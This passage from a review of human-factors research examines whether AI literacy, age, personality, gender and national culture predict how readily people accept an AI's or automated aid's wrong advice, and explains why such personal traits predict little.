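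People who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to reject the budget after the conversation (standardised regression weight 0.176, p = 0.008). Among people who had first approved it and trusted the assistant equally, about 65% of those one standard deviation above average in literacy would switch to rejecting it, compared with 57% of those with average literacy. The effect is modest and would narrowly miss significance after correction for testing seven personal characteristics.

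None of these switches was necessarily a mistake, because Yazan and colleagues designed the task so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer. The experiment is therefore evidence about who defers to an AI over experts, and those people may not be the same ones who miss an AI's errors.

People who rated themselves as more AI-literate relied on the assistant more, even though they also rated it as less honest and unbiased. Yazan and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. These people may have been too sure of their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have found the arguments useful without thinking highly of the assistant.

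Another experiment gives some support to the idea that they were too sure of themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had people solve logic problems with an AI's help and then estimate how well they had done. People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. If self-rated literacy partly measures confidence, a high score could mean that someone feels no need to check the AI's answers.

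Asking people how familiar they are with specific AI terms is probably better than asking whether they are good with AI. Yazan and colleagues adapted their questions from an older survey about the web, in which familiarity with specific terms predicted people's observed skills better than a general self-rating did. However, a reviewer who knows the word "hallucination" may still fail to recognise one.

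Yazan and colleagues also measured the Big Five personality traits, with two questions for each. More agreeable people trusted the assistant more but were less likely to reject the budget (a weight of −0.142, p = 0.032). They may have wanted to side with the experts, who had given their opinion first. If so, agreeable people might be *more* likely to accept an AI's advice in a workplace where no expert contradicts it. More conscientious people also trusted the assistant more, but conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and neuroticism did not predict people's decisions. The result for agreeableness would not remain significant after correction for the seven characteristics either.

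### Frequent users

Frequent AI users in the flood-barrier experiment trusted the assistant more than other people, but they were no more likely to follow it. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists' past use of AI tools also didn't predict how much they gained from AI predictions.

Colombatto and colleagues found that people who used generative AI more often also relied on it slightly more. In early 2024 they asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, with the option of seeing a plan by ChatGPT. They measured reliance by how closely the text of a person's plan resembled ChatGPT's. The correlation between frequency of use and reliance was only 0.16, so frequency of use explained less than 3% of the variance in reliance. More frequent users were no more likely to ask for ChatGPT's plan.

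In the same experiment, people who thought they were good at planning events asked for ChatGPT's plan less often, and people who thought ChatGPT had been helpful asked for it more often. Colombatto and colleagues also measured general beliefs, such as how accurate people thought AI was and how comfortable they felt with it. But none of these beliefs predicted how closely people followed a plan once they had seen it.

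People's confidence in the AI's information, rated just before each event, did predict reliance, but only weakly. Those who were one standard deviation more confident produced plans about two points more similar to ChatGPT's on a 100-point scale. This may be because people decide case by case how much to rely on an AI. Strong predictors may also be hard to find when so many people followed the advice closely. More than half of the plans written after seeing the advice were over 80% similar to it.

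However, copying a good plan isn't an error. Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans, so a better test of the danger of frequent use would be whether frequent users were less likely to put the step back.

### Awareness of AI's limits

An overall AI literacy score can hide differences between the areas it measures. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts, such as a description of a favourite food, while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. Participants then rated their own AI literacy in three areas.

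Among the 109 participants who had first seen a summary of the AI's supposed values, each extra point on a seven-point scale of awareness of AI's limits was associated with a drop of 4.9 percentage points in the share of the text the AI wrote. Each extra point for recognising AI in everyday technology was associated with a rise of 4.1 percentage points, and each extra point for using AI with a rise of 2.7. Neither rise was statistically significant, although the first came very close. If Gao and colleagues had averaged the three areas into one score, they might have found no association.

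The result supports asking specifically about AI's limits, but it isn't yet a good basis for choosing reviewers. The literacy survey had only four questions, so at least two of the three scores came from a single question. The analysis also didn't adjust for country, although Indian participants' texts contained more than twice as much AI writing as American participants' texts. Accepting fewer suggestions is useful only if the rejected ones are worse than what the person would have written.

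### Knowing that an AI makes mistakes

General knowledge of how often an AI is wrong doesn't tell a reviewer which of its answers are wrong. To work that out, the reviewer also needs a clue in the case itself. The two combine as follows:

odds that the advice is wrong = overall odds that the AI is wrong × strength of the clue

The strength of a clue is how many times more often it appears with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose an AI gives wrong answers 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. A reviewer who knows this but sees no useful clues has to treat every answer as 10% likely to be wrong, so they have no reason to check one before another.

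Suppose the reviewer knows that chatbots invent references and finds one that can't be traced. If untraceable references appear in 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the clue has a strength of 12. The odds become 12 to 9, so the answer is about 57% likely to be wrong. A reviewer who found the same reference but believed that the AI was wrong only 2% of the time would put the chance of an error at about 20%, and might accept the answer.

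General knowledge therefore helps mainly by making a reviewer take clues that an answer is wrong seriously. Without such clues, it can only make the reviewer more suspicious of every answer. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, and a warning lowers both rates to 60%. If 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, the reviewer now accepts two fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones.

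Some of the results may conflict because most of the AI literacy measures cover general knowledge, vocabulary or habits, which could make people either keener on AI or warier of it. Few of them cover the particular mistakes made by the system a person has to check.

### Whether training and warnings help

Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that trained people can still follow an AI's errors. The 44 doctors in the trial, all in Pakistan, had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

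Doctors offered only sound ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered some flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

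Some of the difference may reflect a lack of good advice rather than automation bias. The comparison group had good advice, so a doctor who spotted and ignored every error would still have had less help. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled.

The trial also can't show whether the training worked. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), required every doctor to complete the course beforehand, so there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse. To find out, researchers would have to choose at random who takes the course, then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would need about 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation.

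Warnings are cheaper than courses, and many chatbots already display one. Colombatto and colleagues told participants that generative AI can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information. Of the people who chose to see ChatGPT's plan, 15% included the step that the researchers had removed from it, compared with 30% of those who planned without it. People who choose to ask for help may be worse at planning, so the second experiment, with 300 people, assigned the advice at random and removed three steps from each plan. Participants who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps, while those who worked alone included 25%. Seeing the advice therefore made people leave out more than a quarter of the missing steps they would otherwise have included. The experiments can't show whether the warning helped, because no group saw the advice without it, but it clearly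 wasn't enough to prevent these omissions.

Gao and colleagues' experiment tested a different sort of warning, a summary of values that showed how the AI had answered questions about matters such as religion and the importance of family. The AI wrote 36% of the text for people who didn't see the summary and 24% for those who saw it before doing anything else. Two other versions, in which people first answered the same questions themselves, had no significant effect. The evidence for the successful version is weaker than it looks, because the analysis counted two texts by the same person as if they came from different people.

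Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the summary, so if the summary reduced people's use of the AI, it probably made them warier of its suggestions in general instead of helping them pick out the biased ones. That may be good for someone who wants to write in their own voice, but it could lead a reviewer with an accurate aid to reject a lot of good advice.

Training on a system's particular errors looks more promising, as the process-control experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggested. An employer could test whether candidates know those errors by showing them 20 outputs from the system they would review, half containing its typical mistakes, and asking in what order they would check them. Candidates who understand the system should put more of the faulty outputs near the top, even if they can't define technical terms such as "token".

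## Judging by age

Employers already know roughly how old their reviewers are, but they can't easily infer susceptibility to automation bias from age. Some people expect older reviewers to accept an aid's output more readily because checking it takes them more effort, while others expect them to accept it less readily because they are warier of new technology. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, thought it unclear which of these explained the age differences that researchers had seen. Experiments still disagree, and most compare students with retired volunteers, so they are weak evidence about older people who are still working, such as a 58-year-old radiologist.

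### Where older people relied more

The clearest evidence that older people accept more wrong advice comes from a simulated medication reminder, which Ho, Kiff and colleagues describe in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*. Older adults trusted the system more than younger adults did, and they more often missed doses it failed to flag and took incorrect amounts it recommended. These errors were most common when the system was highly accurate, but they were also frequent when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

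The older participants made these errors even though they tended to monitor the system more than the younger ones did. Ho and colleagues suggest that people with a weaker working memory have to look again because they forget what they saw, and that someone who can't keep the correct dose in mind has nothing to compare the system's dose with. If so, the older participants got less out of checking.

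Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, had 60 students and 60 adults aged about 71 run a simulated warehouse. Participants matched barcodes on incoming packages while an aid signalled when an outgoing truck was full. They could check the truck themselves, but doing so hid the packages. The aid was correct for 90% of trucks in the first three 20-minute blocks and 60% in the last. Its errors were all false alarms for half the participants and all misses for the other half.

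In the first block, the older participants depended on the aid for 73% of trucks and the students for 45%. Mayer and colleagues analysed the age groups separately, but the gap is about one standard deviation, far too large to be due to chance. Age group explains about 20% of the variance in dependence, more than most questionnaires. The groups still overlap a good deal. If one student and one older adult were picked at random, the student would be the more dependent about one time in four.

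The older participants accepted alerts more readily than the students did, whether or not the alerts were reliable. In the last block, when the aid missed some full trucks but never gave a false alert, the older participants complied with 93% of alerts and the students with 79%. When the aid raised a false alarm for four trucks in ten, the older participants complied with 55% of alerts and the students with 34%.

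That readiness lowered scores substantially. Dispatching a full truck gained 100 points, and dispatching one too early lost 200. Even when only one truck in ten had a false alarm, checking after every alert would have saved about 30 points per truck. A two-second check would have lost about three points, because the packages were worth about 1.4 points a second at the time limits. That rate was the same for both age groups, since older participants had more time for each package and earned more for it. Points alone therefore don't explain why older participants checked less, although switching between the tasks may have taken them more effort.

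Ho and colleagues argue that older people become more complacent than younger ones only under a high workload. They cite a flight simulation by Vincenzi and Mouloua in which people handled three tasks at once and older adults missed more of the automation's failures. Two similar studies with only one or two tasks found no age difference. These were separate experiments, though, and may have differed in other ways.

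### Where they relied less, or about the same

In an X-ray screening task, older people seem to have used an aid too little. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, tested 45 young and 45 elderly adults, some with an aid that had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. The aid made the young adults better at telling luggage with a target from luggage without one, but it did not help the older adults, although both groups thought it equally accurate. Anyone who always followed the aid's advice would have had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.96. Unless the older adults did that well without the aid, they must have disregarded a lot of useful advice.

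Older adults also relied less on the aid in Johnson's *Type of automation failure* (2004), which used a flight simulation. Participants watched a radar screen and a set of engine gauges, and the aid monitored the gauges with 80% accuracy. Trust did not differ with age. Johnson attributed the difference in reliance to how heavy people found the workload. Ho and colleagues give the same explanation for the opposite result, in which older adults relied more on the aid. Workload may well matter in both cases, but it fits both results equally well, so an employer can't use it to predict whether older workers will rely on an aid more or less.

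Other experiments found no difference between age groups. In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012) asked 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83 to answer 30 questions about managing diabetes, which none of them had. Some worked alone, and the rest used a simulated phone app that was wrong on ten questions. The app raised accuracy from 49% to about 64% among the students and from 54% to about 65% among the older adults. Age made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the app's advice.

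Both groups probably accepted most of the app's errors. Someone who always agreed with the app would have scored 67%. If people accepted nine in ten of its correct suggestions, a score of 65% means they got only one or two questions right out of the ten where the app was wrong.

The app's appearance affected trust only among the students. Some participants received its advice with a picture of gears, and others with a photograph of a smiling doctor. The students' trust averaged 4.5 out of 7 with the gears and 5.4 with the doctor, while the older adults' stayed between 5.1 and 5.2. Results from the gears alone might have suggested that older people trust machines more.

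In *The Effect of Age and Advice Accuracy on Compliance with Decision Support*, Vallance (2003) studied people closer to working age. Forty-eight people, in groups aged 20 to 40 and 41 to 69, picked which of four grey circles stood out most from the background and then saw a computer's choice. Both groups complied less when the advice was mostly wrong, and age had no significant effect. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. If dependence rose steadily with age at the rate the warehouse results imply, a 25-year gap would produce a difference of about half a standard deviation. A study of this size would detect that only about 40% of the time.

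In the map-search experiment on working memory, the students and the older adults did not differ significantly in complacency, even though the older adults had much lower memory scores.

### Advice from AI

Recent studies of AI advice tend to find that older people rely on it less. In Correia's *Exploring Generation Z's Use of AI Advice in Business Decision-Making* (2024), members of Generation Z (then in their late twenties or younger) gave AI advice more weight in two hypothetical business decisions than members of Generation X (mid-forties to late fifties). The two generations did not differ in general trust in AI. Older people also switched to the AI's answer less often in Kornowicz and Thommes's online advice experiment. Neither result shows which age group rejects more *wrong* advice.

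*When AI Persuades* (2026) compares people's trust in an AI when its explanations were sound and when they were deliberately misleading. Younger people's trust hardly changed. With misleading explanations, trust fell by about 0.6 points among people aged 45 to 64 and by 1.07 points among those aged 65 and over, although the oldest group was small. This suggests that older people were better at recognising a bad explanation, which is more useful in a reviewer than general wariness. However, the comparison measured trust, not reliance.

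Opinion surveys also find older people less keen on automation. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* contrasts older people's negative opinions of self-driving cars with their excessive trust in automation in laboratory experiments. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that older decision-makers are less satisfied with AI advice, probably because they are less familiar with the technology.

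The trust that older people show in machines in experiments may partly reflect a greater tendency to trust in general. Bailey and Leon, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust*, combined 38 sets of data on general trust and found that older adults were more trusting than younger adults by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap was 0.33 when there were signs that trust was undeserved. With an average gap of 0.22, age explains only about 1% of the variance in trust.

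Sorting the results by outcome removes some of the contradiction:

| Outcome | Higher in older people | No clear difference | Lower in older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Medication reminder | Johnson's flight simulation; AI in business decisions | Misleading AI explanations |
| Use of the aid | Warehouse | Diabetes app; grey circles | X-ray screening; Johnson's flight simulation; AI in business decisions |
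| Acceptance of the aid's errors | Medication reminder; flight simulation with three tasks | Map search | None |

In experiments on older kinds of automation, trust stays level or rises somewhat with age, while use of the aid rises in some experiments and falls in others. The few experiments on errors suggest that acceptance of wrong advice stays level with age or rises, and that the rise appears when people are busy. None of those experiments used a chatbot.

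### Ageing, birth cohort and experience

Comparing 20-year-olds with 70-year-olds at one moment can't show whether ageing causes a difference, because the two groups also grew up with different machines. A 73-year-old in the diabetes experiment was born around 1939 and was about 40 when personal computers began to reach offices, whereas a 73-year-old today was born around 1953 and may have used computers for most of a career. If generational habits explained an age difference in 2003, when the youngest people in Vallance's older group were 41, the people with those habits would now be about 64 or older.

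Experience with the particular technology varies even more. Pak and colleagues, who tested a phone app as the aid, note that 52% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone in 2011, compared with 11% of those over 65. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 47 of 56 younger adults had used a language model before, compared with nine of 74 older adults. Researchers can't easily adjust for a gap like that, because a comparison of experienced users would include only nine older people and a comparison of beginners only nine younger ones.

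The same two groups reported similar trust in AI. The older adults were more confident in their own answers to moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, and they scored lower on every cognitive test except vocabulary. These differences could affect susceptibility in opposite directions, so a finding of no age difference might only mean they cancelled out.

Age gaps in experience with AI are also shrinking. *Older Adults' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,008 Americans aged 18 to 96 and found that most of the older respondents had at least some familiarity with AI. Findings about 70-year-olds who have never used a chatbot may soon apply to few people.

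Older people may also need more time to learn how an aid fails. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which three machines produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the faults. With practice, younger adults began checking the worst machine more often, but older adults did not. Sanchez found that older adults adjusted to the kind of error an aid made, but more slowly. A short experiment could therefore exaggerate a difference that would fade after a few weeks in a job.

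Comparing only young and old adults makes age look like a better predictor of dependence than it would be in a workplace. In the warehouse experiment, which compared students with retirees, dependence rose by about 0.57 percentage points per year of age, assuming a linear increase between the two groups. Age explained 20% of the variance in dependence in that sample, but the same rise would explain only about 5% among employees whose ages had a standard deviation of 11 years.

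### Older professionals

Researchers have rarely compared older and younger professionals on work that both do every day. Pak and colleagues left out people with diabetes because older patients would have known more about the disease. This tests the effect of age more cleanly, but it also removes the knowledge an older professional brings to the job.

Knowledge of the task may matter more than age. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced readers coped best with wrong advice, and they were probably also the oldest. Sanchez found that young adults who had driven farm vehicles relied less on a simulated vehicle's alarms than people who hadn't. Older professionals also differ from retired volunteers because professionals who found the work too demanding may already have left it.

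Older professionals may still be susceptible to automation bias. Knowledge can help a reviewer recognise a wrong answer, but it may not make up for having too many things to watch at once. An employer has little reason to prefer younger or older reviewers, and the law also limits choosing by age.

The pace of work could matter more than age. With the diabetes app, older adults took about 77 seconds per question and students about 35, and the two groups were equally accurate. Pak and colleagues had allowed the older adults four minutes per question and the students two. A hospital that gives every reader 40 seconds per scan might find an age difference that a longer limit would remove, so it should test its readers at the speed the job requires and then again with more time.

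## Judging by personality, gender and culture

Employers need a questionnaire to learn about an applicant's personality. Some personality traits are associated with slightly more trust in AI, but there is much less evidence on whether they predict who accepts wrong advice, and that evidence is of little use to employers. Differences between men and women, and between people from different countries, are also too small or too uncertain to help much in choosing individual reviewers.

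### The Big Five and trust

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits:

- *Openness* is curiosity, imagination and interest in new experiences.
- *Conscientiousness* is a tendency to be organised, plan ahead and follow rules.
- *Extraversion* is a tendency to be sociable, energetic and assertive.
- *Agreeableness* is a tendency to be kind, cooperative and trusting.
- *Neuroticism* is a tendency to feel anxious, sad or tense.

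Personality, gender and culture could plausibly affect automation bias. For example, a conscientious reviewer might check more carefully, while an agreeable one might be reluctant to contradict the aid.

Between 2008 and 2021, researchers published at least 58 papers on personality and trust in AI systems, mostly robots, self-driving cars and chatbots. Each Big Five trait was measured in about 20 of the papers, with slightly more for extraversion. The table shows how many papers reported a significant link between each trait and trust as a main finding.

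Chien, Lewis and colleagues asked 360 students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey how much they trusted automation in general (*Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five*). Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2025) measured propensity to trust AI among students in Switzerland and included 97 of them in this analysis (*Trusting the Machine*).

| Trait | Papers linking it to more trust | Papers linking it to less trust | Chien and colleagues: correlation | Karg and colleagues: standardised regression weight |
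|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Openness | 8 | 0 | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 5 | 1 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Conscientiousness | 3 | 2 | 0.17 | −0.26 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 3 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.29 |

The link with agreeableness is the best established. Nine papers found a statistically significant link, all in the same direction, whereas only about one paper in 20 would find one by chance if none existed. But the link is small, as a correlation of 0.21 explains about 4% of the differences in trust. It is also partly true by definition, because psychologists count readiness to trust others as part of agreeableness.

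Researchers have also often linked openness to trust, but there was no sign of a link among the 360 students. The evidence consistently suggests that neuroticism goes with less trust, although only three of about 20 papers reported this as a main finding.

The results for conscientiousness conflict. More conscientious people had less trust in a robot that prepared food at home, but more trust in a voice assistant that helped them shop. Karg and colleagues found less trust among conscientious students, but the only other study they knew of that linked the trait to attitudes to AI had found conscientious people more forgiving of AI's drawbacks.

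In Karg and colleagues' sample, the five traits together explained 15% of the variance in propensity to trust AI, or about 10% after adjusting for the number of traits. Even 10% may be too high, because the researchers left out eight people whose answers had an unusually large influence on the analysis, which can make the data look more consistent than they were. They also used only three questions per trait.

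### The Big Five and behaviour

The few results on behaviour don't match the results on trust. In the flood-barrier experiment, more agreeable people trusted the AI assistant more but were less likely to follow it. In Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment, more open people switched to the AI's answer less often, although openness is usually associated with more trust. Each result appeared only once, among several tests. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance itself and found no significant link with any of the five traits.

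The effect of a trait on trust may also change after an aid makes a mistake. Merritt and Ilgen found that extraverts trusted automation more, particularly early on. In a later experiment, extraverts again started with more trust in an automated agent, but their trust fell after it gave an unexpected wrong answer, while introverts' trust rose. A questionnaire given at the start would have identified the extraverts as the greater risk, even though they became warier after the error.

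The demands of a task can matter more than personality. In one experiment, 161 students looked for threats on two or four displays from a simulated unmanned vehicle, with automation that was either 75% or 95% accurate. The number of displays had the strongest effect on performance, workload and stress. More neurotic students performed worse only in some conditions, and the effects of the other traits also generally depended on the task.

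Findings like these are easy to get by chance. Five traits and four combinations of workload and accuracy allow 20 comparisons for each outcome, and about one would be significant even if personality had no effect. The researchers doubted that a single personality profile would be useful for selecting operators. They thought employers would need a separate profile for each type of automation, and perhaps for each field of work.

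Small samples make a real effect even harder to find. *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems* describes an experiment that compared the five traits with complacency scores and task performance in 48 people, which is too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.2.

### Locus of control

People with an external locus of control attribute more of what happens to them to luck, other people or circumstances. People with an internal locus think that what happens to them depends mostly on their own actions, so they might be less willing to leave a decision to a machine.

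Seven of the 58 papers measured locus of control, and in two of them people with a more internal locus trusted AI less. In one of the two, 171 adults played a card game in which they saw four cards and guessed whether a fifth would be higher or lower than the fourth. Some received no advice, some received suggestions supposedly from an AI, and others suggestions supposedly from earlier players. People who were more neurotic also trusted the advice less.

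Each person played only ten rounds, so individual scores would be noisy. Players could also estimate the odds themselves (the card after a three is probably higher), so the game is a reasonable test of whether people prefer their own judgment. An internal locus of control may have much the same drawback as high self-confidence.

### Gender

Researchers disagree about whether men or women trust AI more. Karg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which men trusted it more and another study that found no difference. In their own sample of 54 men and 51 women, average propensity to trust AI was almost the same, at 2.92 for men and 2.82 for women on a five-point scale. They would have needed 128 people for a good chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, so a modest gap in either direction remains possible.

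*Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) found that women trusted a security robot more than men did. The researchers showed 200 people, 63% of them men, a two-minute video of the robot checking visitors' badges. It let two men through, then drove a third away with a strobe light after he seemed confused by its instructions. Women's willingness to rely on the robot averaged 3.89, compared with 3.39 for men.

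Gender explained less than 3% of the variance in these ratings. Women also rated the robot's ability and benevolence higher, but not its integrity. None of the differences would remain significant after correcting for testing these four ratings. The robot dealt only with men in the video, which may have made the risk more vivid to male viewers.

Neither study adjusted for experience with technology, so neither can show whether a gender difference would remain after such an adjustment. Karg and colleagues suspect that technical affinity may account for some of the earlier differences. Their own result only weakly supports this. The gender difference was small among their participants, who were all on a business IT course and had used generative AI, so the men and women probably had fairly similar experience. But the sample was too small to establish that the two groups were alike.

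Both studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Gallimore and colleagues describe another experiment in which men reported more trust in a robot adviser, but women more often asked it to choose for them. The difference in behaviour wasn't statistically significant.

### Cultural values

Much of the research on culture uses dimensions that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. Three of them could plausibly affect how people use automation:

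- *Individualism* is how far people see themselves as responsible mainly for themselves and their close family, and not as members of a larger group that protects them in return for loyalty.
- *Power distance* is how far less powerful people accept that power is unequal. Someone who defers to authority might also defer to a machine that seems authoritative.
- *Uncertainty avoidance* is how threatened people feel by unfamiliar or unclear situations. Such people might welcome a definite answer from an aid, or might distrust an aid that sometimes fails.

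Hofstede's score for a country can be wrong for the people an employer is considering. Of the three nationalities that Chien and colleagues studied, his scores put Americans lowest in uncertainty avoidance and Turks highest in power distance. When the researchers measured the values of the students in their study, the Americans were highest in uncertainty avoidance and the Turks were lowest in power distance. Students may differ from the IBM employees Hofstede surveyed, and the countries have also changed in the past half-century.

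The students' own values predicted their trust only weakly. Individualism correlated with trust at 0.19 and uncertainty avoidance at 0.18, so each explained less than 4% of the variance. Power distance did not correlate significantly with trust. These correlations also varied by country. Uncertainty avoidance correlated with trust at 0.30 among Americans and 0.20 among Turks, but at −0.05 among Taiwanese.

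### American, Taiwanese and Turkish students compared

The same students, 120 from each country, then supervised five simulated drones for two ten-minute sessions, searching for targets with an automated aid (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*). When a drone reached its destination, the student had to decide whether a blurry picture contained a particular target. The aid put a red border around the picture if a target was likely, yellow if less certain and green if unlikely. Students could click a button to get a clearer picture after three seconds.

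The aid was right 80% of the time for half the students and 60% for the rest. The researchers had told everyone it was fairly but not perfectly accurate. They expected the Turkish and Taiwanese students to check more than the Americans, partly because they thought people in Turkey would be slower to trust.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust in automation (out of 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
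| Pictures checked | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Wrongly followed the aid after its first failure | 33% | 34% | 45% |

The Turkish students trusted automation least, but they also checked least. They agreed with the aid's red and yellow alerts about as often as the other groups, but accepted fewer of the correct ones and more of the false alarms. This looks more like difficulty telling good advice from bad than a greater readiness to accept it.

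The figures in the last row are shares of all decisions, not only of those in which the aid was wrong, so they are not overreliance rates. Because they are higher than the aid's average error rate of 30%, wrong advice must have been unusually common after the first failure, and the Turkish group may have happened to see more of it.

The differences in behaviour were small. Nationality explained about 2% of the variance in checking and about 2% in wrongly following the aid after its first failure. The analysis also counted each person's two sessions as if they came from different people, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

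It is also unclear whether culture caused the differences in checking. The Taiwanese students used a computer for about 31 hours a week, the Americans for 25 and the Turks for 18, and their rates of checking followed the same order. The Americans studied information science, while the other two groups studied business. Each country's students came from a single university.

In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues separately analysed how the same students navigated the drones. An automated planner offered new routes to prevent collisions. When it did not show what danger it had detected, the Taiwanese students accepted about 11 new routes on average, while the American and Turkish students accepted between five and six. The researchers describe the Taiwanese students' behaviour as automation bias.

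That label doesn't fit well, because the new routes always avoided the danger and only 10% of the alerts were false. Accepting every suggestion would have prevented all the collisions between drones and caused only a few unnecessary detours, so the other two groups probably relied too little on the planner. When the display also marked the danger, the American and Turkish students accepted about 13 routes on average, and the three nationalities no longer differed significantly. Marking the danger therefore removed most of the apparent effect of culture, although each version of the planner had only 30 users per country.

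### From a country to a person

Even a real difference between two countries would be little help in judging any one person. Suppose people in one country accept 37% of wrong advice on average and people in another accept 43%. In both countries, individual rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The six-point gap is then 0.3 standard deviations.

The share of the two curves that overlaps is

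2 × Φ(−d/2)

where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. With d = 0.3, this is 2 × Φ(−0.15), or about 88%. If a manager picked one person at random from each country, the person from the "more susceptible" country would be the *less* susceptible of the two about 42% of the time.

If the manager hired only from the country with the lower average susceptibility, 44% of the people ruled out would be in the less susceptible half of all candidates. Many countries also forbid employers to select staff by national origin or sex.

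Groups with larger differences also overlap considerably. The American and Turkish students differed in initial trust by about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Their scores would still overlap by about 71%, and a randomly chosen Turkish student would trust automation more than a randomly chosen American student about 30% of the time.

To test whether culture matters, researchers could measure it in each person instead of inferring it from nationality. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) planned to do this with about 100 Americans, who would report the norms they see around them and then play a sorting game with a robot. The robot would sometimes be too slow but would never sort a piece wrongly. The game could therefore show who hands over too much work, but not who accepts a wrong answer.

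### National enthusiasm for AI

Surveys often ask people in different countries whether AI excites or worries them. There is little evidence that people in more enthusiastic countries are more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Someone may be enthusiastic because they expect AI to help the economy, and still check its answers. People in different countries may also use the same answer scale differently.

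The drone experiment comes closest to testing whether surveys of trust predict automation bias. A survey of those students' trust would have ranked the Turkish group as the least likely to follow a faulty aid, but that group accepted the most false alarms. Results from three groups of students can't establish a general rule. A proper test would give people in many countries the same seeded errors and compare the results with national surveys. The nine-country experiment on identifying aircraft shows that research on this scale is possible.

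Even if the surveys predicted average overreliance, they would be of little use to most employers. A hospital choosing among ten radiologists who all grew up in the same country would have to give all ten the same score.

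## Why personal traits predict so little

People using the same aid can differ widely in how many of its errors they accept, and Swaroop and colleagues found that these differences persist at least from the first half of a session to the second. Personality, attitudes and thinking style usually explain only a few per cent of this variation. Poor measurement is part of the reason, but better measurement alone probably wouldn't make these traits useful predictors. The bigger problem seems to be that they are only distantly related to how a person uses a particular aid on a particular task.

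### Noise in the scores

How far noise weakens an observed correlation depends on the measurement reliability of both scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trait score × reliability of the behaviour score)

The Monitoring scale has a reliability of about 0.77, and a test with four seeded errors has one of about 0.43. If the true correlation between the attitude and the behaviour were 0.30, researchers could expect to see

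0.30 × √(0.77 × 0.43) ≈ 0.17

The attitude would really explain 9% of the variance but would appear to explain 3%.

A task that produces automation bias in experiment after experiment may still be poor at revealing who is most prone to it. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) give reasons to think so in *The reliability paradox*. They had 154 students each do three or four well-known psychological tasks, then repeat them about three weeks later. The tasks produced the usual effects, including the Stroop effect, which had appeared in every attempt in a large replication project. But the reliability of the students' individual scores ranged from 0 to 0.82 and was mostly low. The same students also filled in an impulsiveness questionnaire, whose scales had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91.

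An effect is easy to reproduce when everyone shows it to about the same degree, but the small differences between people are then hard to measure reliably. Hedge and colleagues had students report which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it. The researchers could measure each student's slowdown from the surrounding arrows to within about 15 milliseconds, but the students differed so little that the measure's reliability was only 0.40 in the first group and 0.57 in the second. Similarly, an aid whose errors fool 95% of people clearly demonstrates automation bias but is a poor test of who is most susceptible.

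Subtracting one score from another makes matters worse. Some researchers measure complacency as a person's accuracy when the aid is right minus their accuracy when it is wrong, as in the map-search experiment. If the two scores vary equally, have an average reliability of R and correlate with each other at r, the reliability of the difference is

(R − r) / (1 − r)

If two scores each have a reliability (R) of 0.70 and their correlation (r) is 0.50, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.40, because subtracting one from the other removes much of the real variation between people but not the measurement noise.

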